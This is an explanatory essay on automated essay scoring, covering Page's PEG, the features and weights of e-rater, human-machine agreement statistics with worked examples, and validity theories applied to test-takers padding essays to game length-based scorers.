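# Automated scoring of writing: why surface features stop measuring skill when test-takers adapt

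## How a computer scores writing, and what proxy features are

In automated essay scoring, a computer program marks written work by measuring properties of the text, such as the number of words, the number of spelling errors and the average word length, and combining them into a mark close to the one a human reader would have given. Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut, a former high school English teacher, began the first such system, Project Essay Grade (PEG), in December 1964. Companies and researchers built several rivals in the 1990s, and such programs now help mark large admission and language tests. Related programs mark short answers for their content in subjects such as biology and computer science.

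Automated scoring was originally meant to save labour. Page (2003) recalled in *Project Essay Grade: PEG* that one writing assignment often left a high school teacher with 150 papers to mark. The College Board, the American testing body that paid for the first trials, was marking hundreds of thousands of essays a year by hand.

### Human marks and how to compare them

Every scorer of this kind starts from marks that people have given. Readers for large tests usually mark holistically, giving each essay a single number for its overall quality. On many American tests the number runs from 1 to 6, and a written guide describes each level. One such test is the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), a graduate admissions test that includes an essay on a general issue. *Automated Evaluation of Writing* (Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, 2020) lists what a high-scoring issue essay typically contains: a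 clear and insightful position, compelling reasons or persuasive examples, a focused analysis that connects its ideas, effective vocabulary with varied sentences, and command of standard written English, though minor errors don't lower the score. Together these make up the construct, the term in educational measurement for the skill or quality that a test is meant to measure.

Readers value different qualities in writing. In a 1961 study that Beigman Klebanov and Madnani recount, Paul Diederich and colleagues asked 53 readers, including academics, lawyers, editors and business executives, to sort student essays in order of merit, and deliberately left merit undefined. The readers fell into five groups, which cared most about ideas, form, flavour, mechanics and wording respectively. To judge a claim that a machine marks "as well as a human", we therefore need to know how well humans agree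 with each other.

The usual measure is the correlation coefficient, written *r*, which shows how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together. It is 1 when they do so in perfect proportion, 0 when there is no such relation, and negative when one set falls as the other rises. For example, if reader A gives five essays the marks 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and reader B gives them 3, 2, 4, 6 and 5, both readers average 4. Subtracting that average leaves −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for A and −1, −2, 0, 2, 1 for B. Multiplying each pair and adding the products gives 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 2 = 8. This total is then divided by the square root of the product of the two readers' sums of squares. Each sum is 10, so *r* = 8/10 = .80.

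Quadratic weighted kappa takes into account the size of the disagreements. The mean squared difference between A's and B's marks on each essay is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.8. The mean squared difference expected by chance, calculated by pairing every one of A's marks with every one of B's, is 4. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the first number to the second, or 1 − 0.8/4 = .80. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance. Because the differences are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

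The two statistics are equal in that example, but they differ when one reader is harsher. If reader C gives every essay one point less than B did (2, 1, 3, 5, 4), the correlation with A is still .80, because C's marks rise and fall exactly as B's do. But the mean squared difference grows to 1.8 and the chance value to 5, so kappa drops to 1 − 1.8/5 = .64. Studies of human-machine agreement, meaning how closely automated marks match human marks of the same texts, usually report one or both statistics.

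### Page's trins and proxes

Page (1967), in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, distinguished two possible aims for a grading program. It could analyse the essay's true qualities, which Page called master analysis, or it could simulate the human rating, "without great concern about the way this judgment was produced". Page chose simulation. According to Page, nobody yet understood how readers judge essays well enough to program the process.

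Page coined the words *trin* and *prox* to mark the difference. A trin is a quality that human readers care about for its own sake, such as apt word choice. A prox is something the computer can count in its place because the two tend to go together, such as the share of uncommon words in the essay. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes the 1966 reasoning behind this example, which was that students who choose their words well tend to use rarer ones. Most later writers say "construct" for trin and "proxy" for prox. A proxy feature is a countable property of a text that goes with the construct but is not part of it.

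Page's method of building a scorer is still the basic one. Researchers first collect essays with human marks. Page had 272, written by students in grades 8 to 12 of an American high school, and at least four teachers marked each one independently. The researchers then guess which countable features might go with high marks and write routines to count them. Page's team chose 30. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and an IBM 7040 computer counted the features. Next, a multiple regression, a standard statistical procedure, finds the feature weights that bring the weighted sum as close as possible to the human marks. The program can then use those weights to mark essays that no person has read.

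The sample of marked essays is called the training set, and the scorer's performance depends on it. *Improving performance of automated scoring* (2013), a conference paper, recommends at least 10 to 20 examples at each score point. It also recommends that the training essays resemble the essays to be scored in topic, length and type of language, and come from a similar mix of students.

Here are some of Page's 30 features, with the correlation of each with the teachers' marks and its weight in the regression.

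| Proxy feature | Correlation with human marks | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of word lengths (standard deviation) | .53 | .30 |
| Average word length | .51 | .12 |
| Words on the Dale list of common words | −.48 | −.07 |
| Commas | .34 | .09 |
| Length of essay in words | .32 | .32 |
| Prepositions | .25 | .10 |
| Apostrophes | −.23 | −.06 |
| Dashes | .22 | .10 |
| Spelling errors | −.21 | −.13 |
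| Paragraphs | .06 | −.11 |
| Average sentence length | .04 | −.13 |

A feature's weight differs from its correlation with the marks because the weight reflects only what the feature adds to the others. Use of common words correlates strongly with lower marks but has hardly any weight, presumably because the word-length features already capture most of the same information. Essay length has the largest weight, and spelling has less weight than the use of long and varied words.

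The weighted sum of all 30 features correlated at .71 with the teachers' marks. (For Page's 1966 paper, with 276 essays and 32 features, Beigman Klebanov and Madnani give an adjusted figure of .65.) Squaring .71 gives .50, so the features account for about half of the variation in the marks. The correlation overstates how well the program would score new essays, because the regression weights were fitted to the same essays.

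In a stricter test, Page's team fitted weights on 138 essays and used them to mark 138 others by different students, which four teachers also marked. Page printed the correlations among the five sets of marks under the heading "Which One is the Computer?", and Page's 2003 chapter disclosed that it was judge C. The computer's marks correlated with the four teachers' at .51, .53, .48 and .49. The teachers' marks correlated with one another at .44 to .61, averaging about .55. The program therefore agreed with the teachers slightly less than they agreed with one another on average, but more than the two teachers who agreed least. Page called the five judges indistinguishable from a practical point of view, which seems fair given how noisy the marks were.

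A further experiment addressed the objection that a machine might mark mechanics but never originality. In 1966, 32 Connecticut English teachers gave 256 essays separate marks for ideas, organisation, style, mechanics and creativity, with eight teachers marking each essay. The same 30 counts predicted the pooled marks for creativity (.71) about as well as those for mechanics (.69) or ideas (.72), and predicted those for organisation least well (.62). None of the 30 counts resembles a measure of creativity, and Page acknowledged that the programs largely ignored word order. A more likely explanation, which Page gave later, is that the traits correlate highly with one another and many judges in effect report one overall opinion five times.

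### The features of e-rater

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, has scored essays with its program e-rater since 1999. Commercial rivals kept most of their features secret, but ETS researchers published those of e-rater's second version in some detail. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes ten features, down from more than 60 in the first version, and links each to a recognisable part of good writing.

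Four of the features count errors and serve as proxies for command of written English. Grammar covers faults such as a verb that does not agree with its subject. Usage covers wrong articles and confused homophones, mechanics covers spelling and similar errors, and style covers overused words and very long or very short sentences. To find grammatical errors, the program compares pairs of neighbouring words, and their parts of speech, with a large body of edited text and flags pairs that appear there much less often than expected. It divides the number of errors by the number of words, because longer essays contain more mistakes, and takes the logarithm to make the distribution less skewed.

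Zero has no logarithm, so the program first adds 1 to every error count. Attali and Burstein point out that this makes a long flawless essay look more accurate than a short one. A flawless essay of 150 words gets an error rate of 1/150, while one of 300 words gets 1/300.

The organisation feature is based on what the designers call discourse elements: introductory material, a thesis, main ideas, supporting ideas and a conclusion. People labelled these elements in a large collection of essays, and a program learned from the labels how to identify them in new essays. The feature compares each essay with a minimal five-paragraph pattern: an introduction, three main points with support for each, and a conclusion. A missing element lowers the value, and main points beyond the third don't raise it. The development feature is the average length of the elements, used as a proxy for how fully the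 writer has worked out each idea. Neither feature measures whether the supporting ideas support the main points.

Two features, vocabulary and word length, are used as proxies for the range and precision of a writer's vocabulary. The first uses a published index of how frequent each word is in English, and the second is the average number of characters per word. Both descend directly from Page's example of a prox.

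The remaining two features measure topical vocabulary, meaning the words that suit the particular question, which test developers call the prompt. The idea is that good essays on a prompt resemble each other in their choice of words, and so do poor ones. The program gives each word in an essay the weight

(*F* / *MaxF*) × log(*N* / *n*),

where *F* is the number of times the word occurs in the essay, *MaxF* is the count for the essay's most frequent word, *N* is the number of training essays and *n* is the number of those that contain the word. A word that appears in all 500 of 500 training essays gets log 1, which is zero, because it distinguishes nothing. A word that appears in only 50 of them gets a positive weight. The program makes a similar list of weights for the training essays at each score level, and compares the new essay's list with each by a measure of similarity, the cosine,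 which is 1 for lists in the same proportions and 0 for lists with nothing in common. One feature is the score level whose vocabulary the essay resembles most. The other is its similarity to the vocabulary of the top level.

*Performance of a Generic Approach in Automated Essay Scoring* (Attali, Bridgeman and Trapani, 2010) gives the average weights of these features for GRE issue essays: 30% for organisation, 28% for development, 11% for topical vocabulary, 9% for usage, 8% for mechanics, 5% for word length, 4% each for grammar and vocabulary, and 1% for style. Organisation and development, which together make up 58% of the weight, measure the number of discourse elements and their average length. Multiplying those two quantities gives the number of words in the essay. The designers took care to keep each feature relatively independent of length, but combining these two brings length back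 into the score. Perelman, a critic of automated scoring at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calls length a central element of the e-rater score.

Later versions also measure discourse coherence, sentence variety, and the idiomatic use of prepositions and word combinations, according to an ETS (2020) information sheet.

### A score worked by hand

E-rater turns the features into a mark by standardising each one, taking a weighted average and rescaling the result to match the human scale. To standardise a feature, it subtracts the average for the training essays and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread around their average. This puts letters per word and words per paragraph into the same units. The table below illustrates the calculation with five features and invented numbers.

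| Feature | This essay | Training average (standard deviation) | Standardised value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discourse elements | 8 | 6 (2) | +1.0 | .30 | +.30 |
| Words per element | 60 | 50 (20) | +0.5 | .30 | +.15 |
| Errors per 100 words, sign reversed | 4 | 3 (2) | −0.5 | .20 | −.10 |
| Letters per word | 4.9 | 4.6 (0.3) | +1.0 | .10 | +.10 |
| Index of word rarity | 45 | 50 (10) | −0.5 | .10 | −.05 |

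The products add up to .40. Suppose that across the training essays such sums average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that human marks average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.9. The essay's sum is two thirds of a standard deviation above average, so the essay receives a mark two thirds of a standard deviation above the average human mark, which is 3.6 + 0.6 = 4.2 and rounds to 4. Attali and Burstein match the two spreads this way because a regression's raw predictions vary less than human marks do.

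If the writer expands every element from 60 words to 80 and makes errors at the same rate as before, the standardised value for words per element rises to +1.5, the sum to .70, and the mark to 4.65, which rounds to 5. The sum rises by the same amount whatever the extra 160 words contain.

### Why the counts predict human marks

In a timed test, a fluent writer writes more than someone who struggles over each sentence, and so has more room to develop a point. People who read and write a great deal also tend to know more words, including rare ones. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani explain that a writer who knows many words, including some with subtle differences in meaning, is more likely to pick the precise one than a writer who knows few. These skills may also be linked to reasoning. Perelman summarises an argument by Paul Deane that a writer who has mastered vocabulary, accuracy and fluency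 has attention to spare for the argument and the audience.

Page's data fit the view that the counts reflect lasting traits of the writer. The same students wrote a second essay about a month after the first, and Page correlated each feature across the two. The correlation was .65 for the number of common words, .62 for average word length, .61 for commas and .55 for total length, but only .05 for whether the essay had a title. Most of the features that best predicted marks were stable across the two essays.

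The same underlying ability produces both long, varied, fairly clean text and the qualities that readers reward. The regression captures that the two go together, but not why. It was fitted to good-faith responses, meaning honest attempts at the task, and the association can fail among people who produce the same counts in some other way.

### Agreement on 113 GRE prompts

The prediction is very good for ordinary test-takers. Attali and colleagues took up to 3,000 essays for each of 113 issue prompts and 139 argument prompts from GRE tests between September 2006 and September 2007. In the argument task, candidates criticise a short piece of reasoning. At least two people had marked each GRE essay. The study also used essays from the Test of English as a Foreign Language (TOEFL).

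The study compared generic and prompt-specific scorers. The generic scorer learned one set of weights from essays on every prompt except the one it would mark, using only the eight features that ignore topic. The prompt-specific scorer learned its weights from essays on the same prompt it would mark, using either those eight features alone or the eight plus topical vocabulary. Both were tested on essays outside the training sets. Their marks correlated with the first human reader's as follows.

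| Task | Second human reader | Generic scorer | Prompt-specific, without topical vocabulary | Prompt-specific, with topical vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE issue | .74 | .79 | .79 | .80 |
| GRE argument | .79 | .76 | .76 | .79 |
| TOEFL independent essay | .70 | .76 | .76 | .77 |

On the issue task, the program agreed with a human reader more closely than a second human reader did. The advantage was smaller when measured by quadratic weighted kappa, which was .74 between the two humans and .76 or .77 between human and machine.

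A program's scores can correlate with a human reader's more strongly than two readers' scores correlate with each other. Attali and Burstein wrote in 2006 that this could never happen, but the later figures exceed their limit, and the theory of test scores allows it. Each reader's mark contains some error particular to that reader, caused by a passing mood or a private dislike, for example. A comparison between two readers includes error of this kind from both, while a comparison between the program and a reader includes it from only one. If two readers correlate at .74, the highest correlation that any scorer could reach with one of them is the square root of .74, about .86.

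The scorers' marks also predicted other results slightly better than a human reader's did. The generic scorer's mark on the issue essay correlated at .65 with the candidate's score on the argument essay, compared with .60 for the second reader's mark.

More surprisingly, topical vocabulary improved the correlation by only .01 on the issue task and .03 on the argument task, where readers have more reason to look for particular points. Attali and colleagues concluded that content has no important role in how people mark such essays, even though raters in an earlier study had given topical analysis about 30% of the weight when asked to weigh the dimensions of essay quality. The results do not fully support that conclusion, because the topical features compare vocabularies and do not measure whether an argument is sound. In the 2006 data they were also by far the least consistent features from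 one essay to the next. If people with good arguments also write long, well-organised essays, the other features will already have predicted most of what content contributes to the mark.

High agreement with human readers is easier to reach than it sounds. Attali and Burstein report a common finding that a scorer that only counts words agrees with human readers almost as well as the readers agree with each other, though they say such a scorer is clearly not valid. They preferred to compare marks across essays by the same student, using almost 2,000 students in grades 6 to 12 who had each written two essays for an online practice service. The e-rater marks on the two essays correlated at .59, and the average marks of two human readers at .58. After a correction for the unreliability of both, human and machine marks correlated at .97, so the two methods put these students, who were writing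 for practice, in nearly the same order.

### How testing programmes use the scores

A testing programme can use the machine's mark alone or combine it with a human one. As of 2020, according to Beigman Klebanov and Madnani, the Pearson Test of English used only the mark from a program named the Intelligent Essay Assessor. In 2006 e-rater was the second reader on the Graduate Management Admission Test, and the TOEFL later adopted a similar arrangement. Large language models, which mark a text without a hand-made list of features, have since been used as scorers too.

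A more cautious arrangement uses the machine's mark only as a check score, to decide whether a second person should read the essay (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014). One person and the program each mark the essay. If the marks are close, the human mark stands. If they are far apart, a second person reads the essay and the candidate gets the average of the two human marks. A program that scores poorly then adds reading time. *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), an ETS report, simulated this by biasing the program as if it had learned from weaker candidates, and found that the need for a second human reading rose by between 5% and 8%.

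The GRE used automated scoring alongside human readers before its 2011 revision (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014, *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*), and still did in 2026. ETS's *Understanding Your GRE General Test Scores* says that each essay receives an e-rater score as part of its evaluation on the 6-point scale, and that staff also use software to check for similarities between essays. It does not explain how the human and machine scores are combined. Inspira Advantage (2026), an admissions consultancy and therefore a weaker source, says that ETS averages the two scores if they closely agree. Otherwise, a second person reads the essay, and ETS averages the two human scores.

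How much a test-taker can gain by writing for the machine depends on how the automated mark is used. If the automated and human marks are averaged, a feature that raises the automated mark by one point raises the reported score by half a point, as long as the two marks stay close enough. Under check scoring, the same feature changes the result only if the gap between the two marks grows wide enough to send the essay to another person.

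## Construct validity: what a score is supposed to mean

What an automated score measures is a question of validity, which close agreement with human marks does not settle. Three American professional associations publish joint standards for educational and psychological testing, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support "the interpretations of test scores for proposed uses of tests" (quoted in Shepard, 2016, *Evaluating test validity*). Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of the construct the test is meant to measure. Judging whether an essay test is valid therefore requires knowing what its scores are supposed to show, because the same score could be a good measure of how fluently people write but a poor measure of how well they reason.

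Suppose a testing company reports an essay score as a measure of the ability to write a reasoned argument. A program computes the score mostly from the essay's length and the rarity of its words, and its scores correlate at .75 with those of human readers. The main theories of validity differ on how to evaluate such a score.

### Reliability, agreement and prediction

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. Michael Williamson's *Validity of Automated Scoring* (2024) quotes a 1951 definition by Edward Cureton, under which a valid test must measure something consistently, and that something must be closely related to the test's purpose. The company's program easily meets the first condition because it gives the same essay the same mark every time, but so would a program that only counted the letter *e*. Reliability is necessary, since a mark that fluctuates at random measures nothing,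 but it is little evidence of what the mark means.

Checking a program's scores against raters' scores compares two measures of the same essay. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, the paper that set out the idea of construct validity, the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl (1955) warned that the measure used as the standard may be no better than the test. In their example, a researcher studies whether people who count the dots when copying a certain figure are compulsively rigid, using a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity as the standard. But the psychiatrist rated one easy-going patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, and counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as that. Similarly, if hurried readers give long essays the benefit of the doubt, a program that measures length will agree with them for a reason that has little to do with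 argument.

Many researchers on automated scoring accept this point. Barkaoui and Woodworth (2023), in *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores*, report the view that high correlations with human ratings are necessary for validity but not sufficient. Ben-Simon and Bennett (2007) argued that how a computer produces scores matters even when they are comparable to human ones, partly because a defensible method makes explicit which features of a response earn the score. Mark Shermis and Ben Hamner claimed in a well-publicised 2012 study that programs scored essays as accurately as people did. Perelman's main objection, in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner* (2024), is that they never specified what construct of writing they were measuring. Half of the samples in their study were one-paragraph responses.

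A test score can be used to predict a later outcome. Cronbach and Meehl point out that an employer may use a block test without caring whether workers can manipulate blocks, because the test predicts something the employer does care about. A university could use the company's essay score in the same way if it predicted first-year grades, but that would not justify telling a candidate with a low score that they argue badly.

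### A network of expected relations

Cronbach and Meehl define a construct as a supposed attribute of people that we expect their test performance to reflect. Most such attributes have no single outcome to check the test against, so researchers have to say how the attribute relates to other attributes and to things they can observe. Cronbach and Meehl call this set of relations a nomological network, or network of laws, though the laws may be rough statistical ones. A test gains support as a measure of the construct when its scores behave as the network predicts.

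Their illustration starts with a test that correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test can be used to predict sweating without explaining the correlation. But if someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition. In the example, the test also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at .55 with how badly people think while receiving painful electric shocks, and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with anxiety disorders have the highest average scores, and psychopathic patients the lowest. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the ambition theory. No single result is decisive, but together they make anxiety the better explanation.

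If the company's essay score measures argument, it should rise after a good course in argument, correlate with tutors' opinions of the reasoning in students' coursework, and fall if someone shuffles an essay's sentences. The score might well correlate with tutors' opinions, because students who reason well often write more and know more words. But it would not fall after shuffling, which changes neither length nor vocabulary. Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was faulty. The first is easily the most likely here, because few people would give up the theory that the order of sentences matters to an argument.

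Cronbach and Meehl also show how to roughly bound the share of a test's variance that comes from the construct. If we define creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least .40² = 16% of the reliable variance is irrelevant. If the same test correlates at .60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, a tentative lower limit for the relevant share is .60² = 36%. The true share then lies between 36% and 84%.

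Barkaoui and Woodworth cite a 2010 study by Enright and Quinlan in which essay length accounted for about 60% of the variance in e-rater scores, and a 2006 study by Jones in which it accounted for 85% of the variance in scores from a rival program, IntelliMetric. Part of the 60% reflects writing ability, since developing an argument takes words, but the correlation doesn't show how large that part is. Ability could therefore account for more than 40% of the variance in those e-rater scores, which would be the maximum if length were irrelevant to ability.

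The 1955 paper also contains an argument that favours automated scoring. People first judged temperature by touch, and accepted the thermometer because its readings roughly matched what they felt. The thermometer later proved the better measure and replaced touch as the standard. Automated scorers might likewise improve on the human marks used to train them, and some ETS researchers have argued that they can, because human readers are inconsistent. However, the thermometer was not only consistent but also revealed regularities that touch had missed, such as steady melting points, and physicists eventually explained why mercury expands with heat. The company's program is consistent, but no comparable theory explains why more words should mean better reasoning.

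Researchers cite the advice to test measures against a network of related constructs more often than they follow it. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few psychologists do this testing, so the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### One validity, two threats

By the 1990s, textbooks had long treated content, predictive and construct validity as separate kinds. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at ETS, argued that all three are evidence for a single judgment about what scores mean and whether that meaning justifies acting on them. In this view, validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, adds that scores depend on the test-takers and the setting as well as the questions, so validity can change even when the test stays the same.

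Messick names two major threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct causes differences in scores. Messick thinks every assessment has both to some extent.

Irrelevant variance can raise or lower a score. Messick uses the term construct-irrelevant difficulty for cases such as a history test whose prose is so hard that weak readers fail it despite knowing the history. Construct-irrelevant easiness occurs when some people can do well without the skill, as when a musician in a sight-reading test has already practised the piece. The company's program has both problems. It gives too low a mark to a writer who makes a complete case in 200 plain words and too high a mark to one who has learned to pad. Padding, like other ways of gaming an essay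 scorer, is a form of construct-irrelevant easiness.

Messick admits that deciding what is irrelevant can be "tricky and contentious". For example, skill at explaining mathematics seems irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but American mathematics teachers count it as part of a broader ability they call mathematical power. Vocabulary is similarly hard to classify, because it is part of writing ability in the GRE's description of a good essay but only a minor part of the ability to construct an argument.

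Two kinds of evidence that Messick asks for bear directly on essay scorers. First, researchers should check that test-takers use the mental processes the test is supposed to require, for example by asking them to think aloud. Second, the scoring formula should combine the parts of a performance the way they combine in the skill itself. A weighted sum lets a surplus of one thing make up for a lack of another. That may be reasonable for spelling and punctuation, but a large vocabulary can't make up for a missing argument.

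Messick also made the social consequences of testing part of validity, but a harmful consequence counts against validity only when it results from one of the two threats. If schools began to teach padding because the company's program gives marks for it, the harm would come from what the program measures and fails to measure, and Messick would treat it as evidence that the company had misread its scores. If a university rejects candidates who truly cannot argue, that is a matter of policy and does not make its use of the test invalid.

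### From a performance to a decision

Messick's framework covers almost everything but gives little advice on where to start. Michael Kane tried to fix this in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (Kane, 1990), a report for the American testing company ACT. His first step is to write out the reasoning that leads from a test score to a conclusion or decision, which he calls the interpretive argument. A second argument, the validity argument, gives the reasons to believe the first. The evidence most worth collecting bears on the weakest assumption in the interpretive argument.

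Kane thought researchers tended to collect whichever evidence was easiest to get, and likened them to the pilot in an old joke who announces that the plane is lost but is making excellent time thanks to a strong tailwind. Studies that report human-machine agreement to two decimal places without saying what construct the marks represent are open to the same criticism.

*A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to using Kane's framework, describes its four inferences. Scoring turns the observed performance into a number. Generalisation treats that number as a sign of how the person performs across the test setting, for instance on other essay questions. Extrapolation extends the conclusion to performance in the real world. The last inference, implications, leads to a decision such as admission.

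Generalisation is probably the strongest of the four for the company's essay score, because people who write long essays with unusual words on one question tend to do so on the next. But the score may not mean the same thing on every task. Barkaoui and Woodworth collected 192 essays from 48 learners of English, who wrote on two types of TOEFL task before and after a period of study. The relation between e-rater scores and human ratings of some qualities of writing differed significantly between the two task types.

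Scoring is weaker, because the main evidence for it is the .75 correlation with human marks. Extrapolation looks weakest, because students write coursework over days, often to a set length, and word count is little help in judging which of two 2,000-word papers argues better. On Kane's principle, the company should therefore spend its research budget on comparing its scores with coursework rather than on another study of agreement with human marks.

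Kane also separates what a score means from how it is used. In a later article, Kane says that an interpretation may still be valid when a use based on it is rejected, and that showing the interpretation is valid is not enough to justify the use. The company's score might measure fluency in English well and still be a bad basis for admitting people to law school.

### Validity as causation

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the test's results. A thermometer is valid because changes in temperature make the mercury rise and fall. Correlations can't replace that causal link, because two things may be correlated without either affecting the other.

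On a causal account of validity, an essay score measures skill in argument only if differences in that skill cause differences in the score. A score based on length and vocabulary can fail this test even if it correlates highly with skill in argument. Suppose that wide reading makes people both more fluent and better at argument. Fluent people then write longer essays, so people who argue well tend to score higher, even though their skill in argument has no effect on the score. If a student learned to answer objections properly but wrote as many words as before, from the same vocabulary, the score would not change. Such a score is therefore valid for fluency but not for argument.

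Skill in argument probably does affect length for some writers, because people with more to say write more. This could be used to defend length as a measure of that skill, but the causal definition requires evidence of how the effect works, and a correlation across a group of test-takers does not provide it.

Of the four accounts, those of Cronbach and Meehl, Messick, and Kane treat validity as a property of an inference or interpretation, while Borsboom and colleagues treat it as a property of the test. Messick also held that "validity is a matter of degree, not all or none", whereas *Validity and Truth*, another paper by Borsboom's group, calls a test valid if and only if the statement that its scores measure the attribute is true. That statement is either true or false, whatever the evidence for it. Messick's definition also includes social consequences, which the Borsboom group's definition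 leaves out.

Under all of these accounts, .75 agreement would not prove that the company's score measures argument. The accounts would differ if the program stayed the same but candidates changed their behaviour. Messick could immediately say that the score had become less valid, because validity depends partly on who is responding and how. Borsboom and colleagues would ask whether the attribute still produces variation in the scores, which it may do even if other causes now affect them too.

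### Dropping what the scorer does not measure

Messick presents underrepresentation and irrelevant variance as two separate threats, but in automated scoring the first often leads to the second. Leaving a quality such as argument out of the score does little harm while everyone writes in good faith, because people who argue well keep doing so even though it earns them no marks. Once candidates know what earns marks, they can drop the argument without losing marks and spend the time on features that do earn them.

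In the previous section's worked example of an e-rater-style score, adding 160 words raised the mark from 4.2 to 4.65. A candidate who writes 16 words a minute needs ten minutes to add them. Suppose the candidate had planned to use that time to find the best objection to their own position and answer it, replacing a weaker paragraph of the same length. A human reader would probably notice the improvement, but the program would not raise the mark for it, though it would add 0.45 of a point for the padding. Two equally skilled candidates would then receive different marks if only one knew how the program works, and the difference would be construct-irrelevant variance.

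If the program also measured the quality of the argument, the candidate who dropped the objection would lose marks for it. The gain from padding would shrink and might disappear. Measuring more of the skill therefore protects a score even if the program still counts words. The protection is only partial, because some tricks, such as replacing *many* with *myriad*, take a few seconds and leave the argument unchanged.

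### What e-rater covers

How much of writing ability e-rater measures has been disputed for years. Paul Deane, a researcher at ETS, defended such programs in *On the Relation Between Automated Essay Scoring and Modern Views of the Writing Construct* (Deane, 2013). According to Barkaoui and Woodworth's summary, he concedes that automated scorers cannot measure whether the content is meaningful, how good the argument is or whether the writing is rhetorically effective, and that they measure organisation only indirectly. In this account, they mainly measure the ability to produce fluent and accurate text.

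Deane argues that writers who have mastered the mechanics of writing have attention to spare for the argument and the reader. A measure of fluency and accuracy can therefore distinguish students who are in a position to use these higher skills from those still held back by the mechanics. In later work on the writing process, Deane describes planning and revising as other ways to keep the mental load manageable, so they can free attention too.

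Perelman had already made the opposing case in the 2012 chapter *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. The chapter argues that e-rater measures too little and also gives credit for bad writing. A long string of rambling sentences raises the development feature without developing any ideas. The vocabulary features favour long and rare words, whereas style guides from Gowers to Strunk and White recommend short and familiar ones. Perelman concedes that scientists and engineers have good reasons for their jargon, but says there is hardly any kind of writing in which *plethora* is preferable to *many* or *egregious* to *bad*.

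Perelman also argues that the link between length and quality is a product of short timed tests on unfamiliar topics. Combining College Board reports with data from MIT and elsewhere, Perelman estimates how much of the variation in human marks goes with length:

| Writing conditions | Share of variation in marks that goes with length |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 40–60% |
| One hour | about 20% |
| 72 hours | 10% or less |
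| Untimed psychology essays, limit of 1,250 words | 1.7% |

Time may not be the only cause of this trend. Coursework usually has a prescribed length, so the essays vary less in length than timed ones do, which tends to weaken the correlation between length and score. The students and tasks also differed between studies. Still, the figures show that a scorer relying on length would be of little use for marking coursework, which is a serious problem for anyone extrapolating from the timed test to university writing.

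Deane and Perelman both accept that e-rater measures the production of text and doesn't measure argument, but they disagree about whether producing text fluently is good evidence of arguing well. Deane's reasoning supports conclusions about low scores better than conclusions about high ones. If people need fluency to argue well in a timed essay, a writer without it will probably argue poorly, but a fluent writer with attention to spare may still have nothing worthwhile to say. The reasoning also assumes that writers produced the fluent text themselves, during the test.

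Among people writing in good faith, those who use rarer words get higher marks from human readers, as Page found in the 1960s. Perelman's charge that the features favour poor prose is therefore much stronger as a warning about what students will learn if they find out which words earn marks than as a description of ordinary test-takers.

Some critics think the problem begins with the tests that e-rater scores. Condon (2013), in *Large-Scale Assessment, Locally-Developed Measures, and Automated Scoring of Essays*, maintains that large timed tests underrepresent writing as writing teachers understand it and should not be used even for admissions. Perelman similarly remarks that no boss emails a subordinate to demand a well-organised response to "Failure is necessary for success" within 25 minutes. If they are right, replacing e-rater with human readers would solve only part of the problem.

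### Criteria for approving a scorer

Many testing companies decide whether a scorer is good enough to use by following criteria from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (David Williamson, Xi and Breyer, 2012). The best-known criterion is that the quadratic weighted kappa and the correlation between automated and human marks should both be at least .70. A correlation of .70 leaves about half of the variation in the human marks unexplained. Agreement between the machine and a human should also be no more than .10 lower than agreement between two human readers, and the standardised difference between the average human and machine marks should not exceed .15.

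Williamson, Xi and Breyer ask for five kinds of evidence, and these thresholds apply to only one of them. Some kinds would reveal gaming better than others.

| Evidence | Would it reveal gaming? |
|---|---|
| Fit between what the program can score and the purpose of the test | It can reveal the opportunity in advance, by showing which parts of the construct the program leaves out |
| Agreement between human and automated marks | Only if gamed essays are common in the sample and human readers mark them down |
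| Relations with independent measures, such as course grades | Possibly, if evaluators look separately at people they suspect of gaming |
| Generalisability across tasks and test forms | Hardly, since someone who pads every essay gets consistently high marks |
| Consequences for the whole population and for subgroups | Yes, if gaming is concentrated in a subgroup that evaluators examine |

Gaming by a small share of candidates has little effect on the agreement statistics. Suppose human and machine marks have the same average and each have a variance of 0.8. The mean squared difference expected by chance is then 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If the actual mean squared difference is 0.384, kappa is 1 − 0.384/1.6 = .76. Now suppose 1% of candidates game the program and get two points more than a human would give them. Their squared difference is 4, which raises the overall mean squared difference to about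 0.42 and lowers kappa to about .74. The average machine mark rises by 0.02 of a point, a standardised difference of about .02. The program still passes both tests, although 1% of candidates have marks that are two points too high. Kappa would fall below .70 only if about 2.7% of candidates gamed the program this way.

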